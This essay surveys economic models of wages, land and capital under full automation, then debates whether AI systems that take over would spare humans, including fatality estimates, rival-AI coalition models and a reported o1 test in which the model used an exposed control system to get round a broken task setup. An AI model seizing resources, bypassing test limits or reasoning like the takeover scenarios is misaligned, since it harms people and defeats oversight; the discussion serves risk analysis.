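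Computing power is scarce for now. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once. Working around the clock, 171 million copies would put in as many hours as about 700 million full-time workers, compared with a world workforce of more than three billion. But the same chips could run billions of copies of more efficient models, and the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year. If costs kept falling at that rate in every kind of work, the value of medicine relative to engineering would stay the same, but the number of AI workers competing for jobs would grow thirteenfold each year even if nobody built another chip.

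Smith now gives more weight to the danger over energy. In a preface to the 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he wrote that the real economic threat is AI taking the land and energy people need, and he favoured some legal limit on data centres. A gloomier essay from February 2026, *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith 2026), compares living with AI to "sleeping next to a tiger" and argues that humanity's destiny is mostly out of its hands. The two positions are compatible, because the argument about jobs assumes that people own the AI and that governments can restrain it, and the danger described in the February essay is a reason to doubt both assumptions.

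### An hour's work and a plot of land

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that an AI system can use one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity to do any work a person does in an hour. That is roughly what one powerful AI chip uses in an hour. If chips are so plentiful that electricity is the main cost, nobody will pay a person more than the price of 1 kWh for that hour. A person who works eight hours a day then earns at most enough to buy 8 kWh.

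Suppose also that this person needs 1,000 square metres of good land to grow food. That is little land, since the world's farms and pastures cover nearly 6,000 square metres per person. If sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, solar panels that cover all the ground and convert a fifth of the light will produce 40 kilowatts, or 960 kWh a day. A solar company could therefore offer up to 120 times the person's wage for the land. With panels spaced as they are on today's solar farms, the land would yield about 240 kWh a day, which is still 30 times the wage.

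| Daily amount | kWh |
|---|---|
| Energy in the food one person eats | 2.4 |
| The most that person can earn in eight hours | 8 |
| Electricity to make the food industrially, at 20 per cent efficiency | 12 |
| Solar power from 1,000 square metres, with today's spacing | 240 |
| Solar power from 1,000 square metres, fully covered | 960 |

The company couldn't pay all of this in rent, because it also has to buy panels. At present that leaves little for the landowner. American solar developers commonly pay around $1,000 an acre a year, or about $250 for 1,000 square metres, which many American workers earn in a day or two. AI work also costs much more than the electricity it uses. A powerful chip rents for a few dollars an hour and uses about ten cents of electricity in that time. That difference is the protection Smith describes, and it would shrink if automated factories made chips and panels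 very cheap.

Industrial food could close most of the gap between wages and the cost of food. Some bacteria grow on hydrogen, which factories can make by splitting water with electricity, and people can eat the resulting protein-rich powder. In 2021 Dorian Leger and colleagues calculated that solar panels and microbes could produce more than ten times as much protein per unit of land as any staple crop, and at least twice as many calories. If factories turned 20 per cent of the electricity into food energy, producing one person's food would take 12 kWh a day. Food would then cost the person in the example one and a half times their wage, instead of up to 120 times. At 30 per cent efficiency they could just afford to eat, but would have nothing left for housing, heating or water.

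More efficient AI would undo this gain. If an AI system could do an hour's work for a tenth of a kilowatt-hour, about what a human body uses in that time, the person would earn at most 0.8 kWh for an eight-hour day. That is a third of the energy in their daily food, so their wages wouldn't buy enough to eat even if food factories wasted no energy.

### What the growth models predict

Automation has not lowered average wages over the past two centuries, and most economists expect it to create at least as many opportunities as it destroys. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task humans can. Two economic models show which assumptions matter most.

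Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing each requires. Automation starts with the tasks that require the least. Because the tasks complement each other, people who can do the ones that machines still can't are valuable. Automation pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks, while each additional machine pushes wages up by making the remaining human tasks worth more. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that wages can fall if automation moves faster than people can build machines, even if full automation never arrives.

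In their simulations, wages rise indefinitely if automation is slow and some tasks are never automated. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while the economy goes on to grow by 18 per cent a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. If machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains, wages collapse, then start rising again around year nine, once there are enough machines to make human labour scarce.

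After a collapse, a person earns what a machine doing the same work earns. With the numbers Korinek and Suh chose, the wage falls from about 1.40 units of output to 0.50, just over a third of its starting level.

The prospects are worse when the model includes something that nobody can make more of, such as land, minerals or sunlight. Wages then eventually fall to the return on machines, even if some tasks can never be automated. Owners keep adding machines until the last one earns only enough to cover its wear and compensate its owner for waiting to spend, which together come to 14 per cent a year. A person who competes with that machine earns 0.14 instead of 0.50. A single improvement in technology doesn't raise this wage in the long run, because people respond by building more machines. This closely resembles Tilman's rule, with machines driving down returns as the algae drew down phosphate.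 A worker who needs more than 0.14 to live can't survive on the wage, just as the alga that needed more phosphate couldn't survive on what was left.

Korinek and Suh model the effects of scarce land and minerals separately from the effect of AI on research. If AI also speeds up research, continual improvements in technology can raise wages along with everything else. In an earlier model, from Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2018), machines and humans compete for resources when machines aren't very productive, but more productive machines can support additional humans. The model shows what the economy could provide, but people might not receive it. UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports Korinek's concern that superintelligent entities would control a growing share of scarce resources and push most people below subsistence.

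In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages. He assumes that AI can do any valuable work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. AI then takes on all the work that would otherwise hold back growth, such as producing energy. People may keep some other jobs, for example in hospitality or the arts, but nobody can earn more than it would cost to replace them with computing. Workers' share of total income approaches zero.

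Yet Restrepo finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. To prove this, he imagines moving a small, representative group of workers into a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to. A competitive economy would already have made this move if it increased total output, so their work outside the zone must be worth at least as much as before. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if land or energy is also scarce, since the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects workers' losses in that case to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of both. He also shows that the total income from labour, land and other scarce resources apart from computing would still rise. Humans as a group could therefore gain more from owning land than they lost in wages, but workers who own no land would not share in that gain.

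In Restrepo's model, if technology is fixed, the value of an extra unit of computing eventually settles at a constant level above zero, rather than continuing to rise as Smith claims. Wages settle with it, and keep rising only if technology keeps improving. Smith is right that human work never becomes worthless in such an economy, but wages may settle well below the cost of living.

### Living on capital

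People can also live on income from what they own. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson described a future dominated by "ems", computer simulations of scanned human brains. Employers can copy a good worker as often as they like, so wages fall to about the cost of running an em, which is too little for a human to live on. Humans retire and live on shares, property and other investments, mostly away from the dense cities where ems work. Because the economy doubles every month or so, their wealth grows quickly even as their share of the world's total shrinks. Humans with no savings, insurance or charity to rely on may starve.

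If investments doubled every month and prices stayed the same, savings equal to one month's expenses would pay for every later month. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) similarly expect full automation to make most people much richer even if wages fall below subsistence, because people would have income from investments and other sources. Their company, Mechanize, exists to automate work, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

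The difficulty is that many people own almost nothing. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that the poorer half of American households own 1 per cent of publicly traded shares. Homes make up about half of those households' wealth, and a cheap house produces nothing that an automated economy needs. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to attract investment with cheap labour.

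Trammell and Patel's essay builds on the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was mostly wrong about the past. When rich people bought more machines, there were fewer workers for each machine, so returns fell and wages rose. But robots that don't need workers stay useful as they multiply. If AI can do all work, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital, and an ever larger part of it to those who started rich and spent least. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before taxes and benefits, and the highest figure on record for any country is 0.63. Trammell and Patel think the American figure could reach 0.95 even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same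 return.

The economist Brian Albrecht complained in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that Trammell and Patel's essay made it hard to separate several questions, including how fast equipment wears out. That matters to anyone hoping to retire on AI investments. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value a year, so a 30 per cent annual return would only replace the lost value. A commenter on their essay objected that AI systems would end up owning the capital because they would be better than humans at choosing new investments. If so, Hanson's retired humans might own shares in companies that no longer mattered.

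### How owners lose ground

Even owners who invest well can end up with a smaller share of total wealth if they spend more of their returns than AI systems do. Suppose that the wealth of AI systems doubles every year, while humans earn the same returns but spend half of them. Human wealth then grows by half each year. After ten years it is about 58 times as large (1.5¹⁰), while AI wealth is 1,024 times as large (2¹⁰). If the price of land rises in proportion to total wealth, and humans own only a small part of that total, they can then buy about 6 per cent as much land as when they started.

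| Share of returns that humans spend | Human wealth after 10 years | Land it can buy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 613 times | 60% |
| 25 per cent | 269 times | 26% |
| 50 per cent | 58 times | 6% |
| 90 per cent | 2.6 times | 0.3% |

These humans could buy far more of anything factories can mass-produce, such as medicine or industrial food. The only things they would find harder to buy are those in fixed supply.

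Owners with modest and stable expenses can avoid most of this decline, just as an AI economy can if it gives humans a fixed amount. Tenants can't, because their rent grows too. Suppose a tenant starts with 100 units of wealth and pays 10 units in rent at the end of the first year. Their wealth doubles every year before they pay the rent, and the rent also doubles every year. They have 190 units after one year and 360 after two, but paying the rent at the end of the twentieth year leaves them with nothing.

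Trammell and Patel expect natural resources to remain a small part of the economy for a long time. Owners of natural resources now receive about 5 per cent of the world's income. Tenants could still face steep rent increases, because if the world's income doubled every year, a constant 5 per cent share would double too. Rents would rise more slowly if that share fell, or if most of the demand were for minerals and desert instead of farmland.

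People who already owned farmland could keep growing their own food however high the price of land rose. Many people could afford some farmland today. Trammell and Patel calculate that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But landowners would receive enormous offers for their land, and a family that sold and spent the money might never be able to buy land again.

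### Taxes, public ownership and land that cannot be sold

Trammell and Patel recommend a steep tax on large fortunes, ideally worldwide. They think democracies would find it easier to justify than today's taxes, because nobody would need high pay as a reward for hard work. But if one of two similar countries raises its tax, investors may put all their new money in the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade if the return is 5 per cent, or after a year if it is 100 per cent. A tax haven might soon outgrow all the countries trying to punish it, and Moravec's tax in space had the same weakness.

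Land can't be moved abroad to avoid a tax, but Trammell and Patel think a land tax would raise too little to stop inequality from growing, because no government can collect more than the land earns. Keeping people fed is a much easier goal. If governments collected all the rent from the world's farms and pastures and divided it equally, everyone could afford to rent nearly 6,000 square metres. This would remain true however expensive land became, since the payments would rise with the rent. Collecting only about 17 per cent of the rent would cover the 1,000 square metres in the earlier example. The money would have to cross borders, though, because some countries have too little farmland of their own. Bangladesh, for example, has less than 600 square metres per person.

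Public ownership could give people an income directly. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing what it earns. Alaska has done something similar with oil since 1982, investing part of the revenue in a public fund and paying residents a yearly dividend. But in 2016 the governor cut that dividend by about half because the state was short of money. And if a fund paid out half its returns while AI systems reinvested all of theirs, the amount of land it could buy would shrink as fast as in the table.

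Governments could also slow automation. In a simulation by Korinek and Suh, a government that does this keeps wages growing indefinitely, but the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have. A country competing with neighbours that automate faster would find this policy very hard to sustain.

The most direct protection would be to set aside enough land for people and forbid anyone to sell it. This would prevent owners from selling in a crisis and leaving their descendants without land. The law would also have to forbid long leases, which can amount to a sale, and protect the land's water, sunlight and climate. Owners would give up the money they could have made by selling, and they could not borrow against the land.

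The history of Native American reservations shows what can happen when such a rule is dropped. Tribes held most reservation land in common, and individual members couldn't sell it. In 1887 Congress began dividing reservations into private plots. The government declared some of the land surplus and sold much of it to settlers, and many families sold their plots or lost them to fraud and unpaid taxes. By 1934, when Congress ended the policy, tribal land had shrunk from about 138 million acres to 48 million. Settlers who wanted the land had pressed Congress to open it up, and a human reserve could face similar pressure.

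## Would an AI system spare humans because it costs so little?

It might, but only if it cared about humans at least slightly. Sparing them would take so few of its resources that a little care would be enough. This section assumes that property law no longer holds and AI systems can take whatever they want, so humans keep only what the systems choose to leave. Researchers disagree about how likely AI systems are to care slightly, and about whether slight care would do people any good. Competition between AI systems could also greatly increase the resources a system gives up by sparing humans.

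### What would it cost?

An AI system that spared humans would mainly lose time. Expanding as fast as possible would probably make Earth uninhabitable, for example through waste heat, and avoiding this would slow the system down. In 2023 Paul Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Even a very patient system would lose something by waiting, because the universe is expanding and galaxies keep moving out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. At that rate, a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion.

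Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in 2025, likewise estimates that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach. Other ways of keeping people alive would take even less. A system could let the oceans boil and keep people in shelters, or it could scan their brains and run them as software, perhaps using a trillionth of its resources. Many people would regard the second option as death.

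### The case for expecting a little care

A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that helping creatures too weak to demand anything, and Christiano thinks the share is above a millionth. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we know, so he finds it strange to be confident that AI systems would care a million times less about weaker creatures.

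He gives other reasons why AI systems might spare humans. Minds seem to have many different motives, so there are many chances for one of those motives to be kind. Competition would hardly select against kindness that used so few resources. AI systems also learn by imitating people, and developers reward them for treating people well.

One objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI system the values its developers want. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't trying to make humans kind either. Another objection is that kindness may be a human quirk, like a taste for ice cream, that we have no reason to expect in other minds. He replies that any species about to build powerful AI would ask whether the AI would be kind, so humans aren't singling out kindness just because they have it. That is a fair defence of asking the question, but humans are only one example, which is weak evidence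 about how often other minds would be kind.

The possibility that AI systems would spare humans doesn't reassure Christiano. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11 per cent, which implies that about half of takeovers would kill most humans. AI systems might kill people while fighting each other, because they were too weak to win without mass killing, or because they wanted something specific from Earth that was incompatible with human life. Slight kindness might stop a system from killing people for their land, but it probably wouldn't stop one that saw them as a threat.

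In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that if AI systems took over, there would be an 85 per cent chance that they had at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would fail to save them. A small motive would therefore exist and be enough in about 70 per cent of takeovers (0.85 × 0.8). After adding the other ways people might die, he puts the chance of extinction at 25 per cent, with about half of all people dying on average. He calls the work "pretty low-effort notes", and the numbers are guesses. In the comments, he later put the chance that AI systems would care enough about people for their own sake at only about 35 per cent.

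Most of his remaining optimism comes from the possibility of trade. An AI system might spare humans in the hope that aliens would give it something in exchange for them. It might also hope that civilisations it could never contact, including ones in other possible outcomes where humans had kept control, would reward systems that spared humans. Soares doubts that anyone would offer enough, because such civilisations would have so many other uses for their resources.

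### Asking Bernard Arnault for $77

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Soares, gave the best-known reply to the argument that an AI system would spare humans because doing so would take so few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he points out that Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77 of the roughly $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury goods company LVMH. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence won't leave Earth its sunlight just because the loss would be small, as Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it.

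Yudkowsky was making a narrow point against people who expect AI systems to leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is big. If Arnault spent $77 on an expensive biscuit, he would do it because he wanted the biscuit, not because he was rich. If an AI system wanted people to live, the solar system wouldn't need to be big, because human bodies use only a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

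The analogy is awkward because Arnault does give money away, so a prediction that such a rich man would spare something for others would have been right. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* put his donations at about $100 million, more than a million times the $77. That may be too low, since his family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire.

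But Arnault chose those causes. A stranger who writes to him asking for $77 will probably still get nothing, and humans might be in the stranger's position. Arnault could pay for only about two billion things at $77 each, and he has far more than that to choose from. Humans would at least be a less arbitrary choice for an AI system than a random stranger is for Arnault, because people built it and it learned from what they wrote.

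Other commenters pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already had. Someone who would never give a stranger $77 would usually be horrified by the idea of killing him for it. An AI system that had learned this distinction from people might leave Earth alone even if it felt no generosity towards them. The distinction would not matter to a system that only compared final results, since it would be $77 worse off whether it gave the money away or declined to take it.

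National parks may be a better comparison. Countries protect about 17 per cent of the world's land, while Earth makes up only about 0.2 per cent of the mass of the planets. If AI systems protected the same share of that mass, they could easily spare Earth. However, parks are mostly on land that few people wanted, and AI systems would want Earth before any other planet.

Yudkowsky also explains why an AI system might want even the small share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. He cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI asked its o1 model to break into another computer program. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test, so the model searched the network, found a control system that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the program that output the answer. Yudkowsky expects developers to keep rewarding this kind of persistence and to replace any system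 that would stop at a single solar panel. The test shows that a model can be very persistent at a task, but seeking all the Sun's light would take a much more ambitious goal.

### Caring a little and paying a little

An AI system that slightly prefers to keep humans alive may not devote even a small share of its resources to them. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. If the two take up the same space in the basket, the shopper buys only peaches rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples.

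One of Redwood Research's readers suggested numbers that show how much delay matters. Suppose an AI system counts each human death as a loss of 1 point and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. The deaths of all 8.2 billion people would then be as bad as losing 8.2 million stars, so the system would leave people the Sun. But if it could eventually reach 10²¹ stars, it would lose 200 billion of them for each year of delay, by Ord's estimate, so it would wait only about 20 minutes to save everyone.

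A system willing to spend a billionth of its resources on humans, however rich it became, would wait five years. Greenblatt has this kind of care in mind. He points out that even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. His critics think this is a human habit that a superintelligent system would be unlikely to share. Language models might pick it up from people, but nobody has ever had the chance to trade Earth for a galaxy, so we don't know how firmly even people would stick to it.

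### Indifference and the wrong kind of care

Soares's argument about sunlight and fuel assumes only that an AI system is indifferent to people, not that it hates them. He thinks such a system would have another reason to get rid of people, because those who had built one superintelligence might build a rival.

Carl Shulman replied that guarding people would take few resources, since even several AI guards per person would use little energy compared with what is in that person's food. But a completely indifferent system would still choose whichever option used fewer resources, and killing people might use fewer than guarding them. Shulman's point therefore matters most if the system cares a little about people.

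Yudkowsky thinks that a little care for humans is no easier to produce than a lot. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he compares producing a little care to writing an old operating system that occasionally turns into Windows 11, which would still require programmers to write all of Windows 11. This is persuasive if developers have to build the care deliberately, but less so if, as Christiano suggests, care can appear as one motive among many without anybody designing it.

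An AI system might also care about something slightly different from what people want. Soares compares this to people who love nature but would like to remove the parasites that eat animals alive. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a system might likewise keep a version of humanity edited to its own taste. It might grant every human wish, including someone's wish for everyone to die. Or it might value all animals equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, which are the most numerous. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations of how care can go wrong, not as predictions.

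Christiano thinks this makes helpful care sound much rarer than it is. If people tried to help a weaker species that could talk, and it hated what they were doing, they would normally stop and try something else, or they could leave it alone. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI system to keep people and warp them in some way instead of killing them. Farmers have done something similar to chickens, so survival on those terms could still be very bad.

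Developers could try to make an AI system reluctant to interfere at all. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, recommends aiming for systems that are humble, cautious and multilateral. A cautious system would have good reason to leave people as they are, because killing or altering them is hard to undo.

### What rivals change

Caution and kindness both take time, and delay matters much more to an AI system with rivals. A single dominant AI that delayed for a month would lose about one part in 60 billion of what it could eventually have. But if rival AI systems were doubling in size every year, one that paused for a month would end up about 6 per cent smaller than the others. If they were doubling every month, it would end up half their size.

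Christiano considers competition among AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The systems as a group would gain almost nothing by hurrying to expand, but each could gain a lot at the others' expense. Greenblatt agrees that small motives to spare humans could fail to protect them if many systems were racing to expand and couldn't agree to slow down. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* worries that a system might start a nuclear war because it feared that another system would strike first, then rely on a few surviving robots and factories to rebuild.

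Each rival also has less to spare. Making food for everyone in factories, at 12 kilowatt-hours per person per day, would take about 4 terawatts (TW), more than the world's present electricity supply. The table shows what share of its power an AI system would need for this if it controlled all the power, and if it was one of ten equal systems and the only one willing to help.

| Power available to all AI systems | Share needed by a single dominant AI | Share needed by one of ten equal rivals |
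|---|---|---|
| 100 TW | 4% | 41% |
| 1,000 TW | 0.4% | 4% |
| 10,000 TW | 0.04% | 0.4% |

Here too, the burden is heaviest early on.

On the other hand, the more AI systems there are, the more likely it is that at least one cares about humans. If each of ten systems independently has a 5 per cent chance of caring, the chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent.

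The same calculation applies to hostility. Suppose each system has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to protect people, a 5 per cent chance of wanting to attack them and a 90 per cent chance of being indifferent.

| Independent systems | Protector but no attacker | Attacker but no protector | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0% | 90% |
| 10 | 25% | 25% | 15% | 35% |
| 50 | 7% | 7% | 85% | 1% |

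With fifty systems, there would almost certainly be at least one that cared about people and at least one that attacked them. The 5 per cent figures are only illustrative, and real systems might be much more likely to care than to attack, or the reverse.

Real systems would also not be independent, because a handful of companies make the leading models, using similar methods and much of the same text. If ten systems were copies of one model, either all of them would care or none would, and the chance that at least one cared would still be 5 per cent. If they came from two independently trained models, the chance would be just under 10 per cent.

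Similarity among AI systems hurts people's chances if they need only one protector, but helps if they need most of the systems on their side. If ten independent systems each have a 5 per cent chance of caring about people, the chance that at least six care is about 3 in a million. For ten copies of the same model, which would either all care or all not care, it is 5 per cent.

### When is one enough?

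One AI system that protects humans is enough if it can keep them alive with its own resources and the other systems can't or won't stop it. For example, it could run food factories on its own power or build sealed habitats on land it already controls.

A single attacker is enough to endanger humans if it can do harm with few resources and the other systems can't prevent it. Greenblatt's example is a pandemic. Having many rogue AI systems in different situations would make it more likely that at least one had something to gain from mass death. That system wouldn't have to be the strongest, because a virus can spread with little further effort from whoever released it.

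An indifferent AI system could do as much damage as an attacker to anything everyone shares, such as the climate. Greenblatt expects that if even some AI systems wanted to expand industry quickly, they would, unless the others made a deal with them or fought them. A protector that fed people but couldn't stop its rivals from overheating the planet would have to move people into shelters before the heat killed them. At 10 square metres per person, shelters for everyone would need about 82,000 square kilometres of floor space, roughly the area of Austria.

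## Would rival AI systems protect humans or divide what they own?

Rival AI systems would have selfish reasons to protect humans if taking human property would strengthen a competitor or weaken laws the systems relied on. They would have less reason to do so if they could agree on how to share the property, or if humans were too weak to affect the balance of power among them. Humans could also lose what they need without anyone seizing it, if industry and government stopped depending on people.

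### Could the systems block each other?

In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that humans are far less likely to die out if several AI systems share power than if one rules. If one system tried to take the land where people live, its rivals would have a reason to stop it from growing stronger, even if they didn't care about people. Wu thinks they may well succeed, because building a defence should take less time than achieving dominance. Each system would also consider its rivals more dangerous than humans. People could rebuild their strength while the systems dealt with each other, or play the systems off against each other as the Haudenosaunee did with France and Britain.

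Rivalry among AI systems protects humans only if one system would gain more than the others from taking human land. If three systems can take a third each, none falls behind and none has a reason to object. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described such a division in a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Three AI-run organisations are covering the planet with factories that build more factories. One has pulled ahead, but to avoid a conflict the three divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors. Each then expands and fortifies its sector as fast as it can, in case of a later war. Rivalry harms people in this story, because an organisation that left them part of its sector would be weaker if war came.

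The systems could find it difficult to agree on a division, because they would have to decide who gets what, check for cheating and trust each other to keep to their shares. Equal areas might not be equally useful, so a system that expected to lose out from a division might prefer to defend the humans. But an agreement to leave human land alone would need much the same checks and trust. If the systems could reach neither agreement, each might seize what it could before the others did, which is Fazal's explanation for why buffer states so often die. Even a successful defence could kill many people if the systems fought over inhabited land.

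### Would they keep property law for their own sake?

Robin Hanson thinks AI systems would respect human property because they would need property law among themselves. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he argues that short people don't band together to kill all the tall people partly because they know blond people might be next. Similarly, most societies don't take everything their retired people own, even though they could.

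Hanson argues that organising such an attack takes a lot of effort, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. Once people have done it, they can do it again more easily, so everyone has more to fear. Victims who live and work among the attackers also hear about the plan early and can retaliate, suggest a different victim or get help from friends.

*Prefer law to values* compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. You would have few skills to offer there, so you would mostly want the inhabitants to respect your right to your savings, whether or not they shared your values.

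*Might law save us from uncaring AI* begins with the obvious objection that an AI able to take a human's property would seem to gain by doing so whenever the property was worth more than the cost of stealing it plus anything the human might produce with it. Hanson argues that stealing has a further cost, because it damages a legal order that also protects the thief.

A simple calculation shows how large that damage must be. Suppose that humans own a share s of everything, and that AI systems take it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. Each system's property grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − s). Suppose also that the seizure adds a probability p that the system will later lose everything in the same way. On average, it gains only if

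(1 − p) / (1 − s) > 1

which means that p must be smaller than s. If humans own 5 per cent of everything, an added risk of more than 5 per cent makes the seizure a bad bet. If they own a thousandth, a risk of just over one in a thousand is enough. On this reasoning, humans become safer as their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

AI systems would also have reason to worry about precedent because they go out of date. A system that expects newer models to overtake it will one day resemble Hanson's retired people, with property to protect and little useful work to sell.

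AI systems could respect each other's property and still take what humans own, without endangering themselves. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people have property law but never applied it to dodos, and often didn't apply it to people from other cultures. When Dutch sailors took over the dodos' island, people in Amsterdam had no reason to fear losing their own houses. Robbing the old would set a frightening precedent for most people because they expect to be old one day, but no AI system expects to become human, so robbing humans wouldn't threaten AI systems in the same way.

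Hanson's remedy is to keep humans and artificial minds mixed. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he recommends letting artificial minds work, lend and trade through the same institutions as humans. He warns against taxing them especially heavily, which is hard to reconcile with Moravec's plan to support humans by taxing robot companies. Hanson first gave this advice in 1994 about computer copies of human minds, which would remember having been human. Other AI systems might find it easier to treat people as outsiders.

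### Would legal rights for AI make peace pay?

In the law article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law humans and AI systems will probably end up in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, but both would be better off at peace than if both attacked. The table gives illustrative payoffs.

| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
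|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3 each | Humans 0, AI system 4 |
| Humans attack | Humans 4, AI system 0 | 1 each |

If the AI system keeps the peace, humans get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If it attacks, they get 1 by fighting back and 0 otherwise. The AI system faces the same payoffs, so both attack, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both kept the peace.

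Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of the private rights that companies already have. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, lists these as the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. Humans and AI systems could then trade, and they would lose the profits if they went to war. If trade is worth 2 to each side, a side gets 5 from peace and still gets 4 from attacking a peaceful partner. Peace is now the better choice for a side that expects the other to keep it, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so the two sides still need to trust each other.

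In this example, the remedy stops working when trade is worth less than 1 to either side. Trade could lose that much value for the AI system if machines came to do everything people do at a lower cost. Rights would also let AI systems buy land and energy for themselves. They could therefore make an attack less likely while creating the bidders that Moravec expected to price humans out.

### When would a majority expel the rest?

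In 2008 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a mathematical model that captures Hanson's fear of being next. It describes how ruling groups form in countries where no court or constitution can make promises binding. Each party has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can expel everyone else and divide the resources among its members. A group with more than half of the remaining power can then do the same.

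The parties look ahead, so nobody joins a group that would expel them next. A group is stable if it contains no smaller stable group with a majority. A single party is always stable, since it has nobody to expel.

Suppose that humans have 2 units of power and two AI systems have 4 and 5. Any group with more than half of the total of 11 can expel the rest. The AI systems together have 9, so they could expel the humans. But the system with 5 would then have more than half of the remaining 9 and could expel the system with 4. The weaker system foresees this and refuses to take part. Humans would refuse to join either system against the other for the same reason, so all three remain.

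Now suppose humans have 1 unit and three AI systems have 3, 4 and 5. The three systems can expel the humans and stay together. Any two of them could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker, so no pair would agree to it.

This is a borderline case. Humans with exactly 1 unit could join the systems with 3 and 4 to expel the strongest, and that group would be stable because 1 and 3 together balance 4. The parties prefer the stable group with the least total power, because each member gets a larger share, so humans would survive. If humans had slightly less than 1 unit, the system with 4 would have more than half of the group's power and could expel its partners. No system would then want humans as allies, and the three AI systems would expel them.

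| Power of humans | Power of AI systems | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 and 5 | Everyone |
| 0.5 | 4 and 5 | Only the system with 5 |
| 1.5 | 3, 4 and 5 | Humans and the systems with 3 and 4 |
| 0.5 | 3, 4 and 5 | The three AI systems |

Fear of setting a precedent protects humans only while they have enough power to tip the balance between AI systems. If three AI systems have power of 3, 4 and 5, humans need about 8 per cent of the total. Humans who own little may be less tempting to rob, but they are easier to expel if they are also weak. They would be safest if they owned little that AI systems wanted but still controlled something that mattered in a conflict, such as power stations.

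Growth could quickly remove this protection. If humans stay at 2 while the systems with 4 and 5 double every year, they have 16 and 20 after two years. The stronger system then has more than half of the total of 38, so it can expel both the humans and its rival.

The model leaves out several things that could change the result:

- Conflict costs nothing. In reality, a weak party could do serious damage while losing, and AI systems might leave humans alone to avoid it.
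- Nobody can make a binding promise. AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code, or jointly build a system to enforce an agreement. That could help them to protect humans or to divide human property safely.
- Each party wants only a larger share for itself. Even one powerful system that cared about humans could refuse to join a group that would expel them.
- Everyone knows how strong everyone else is. A system that wasn't sure of its own position might be more cautious about starting a round of expulsions.
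- A party either stays or goes. AI systems could instead take most of what humans own and leave them enough to survive.

### Could industry use up what humans need?

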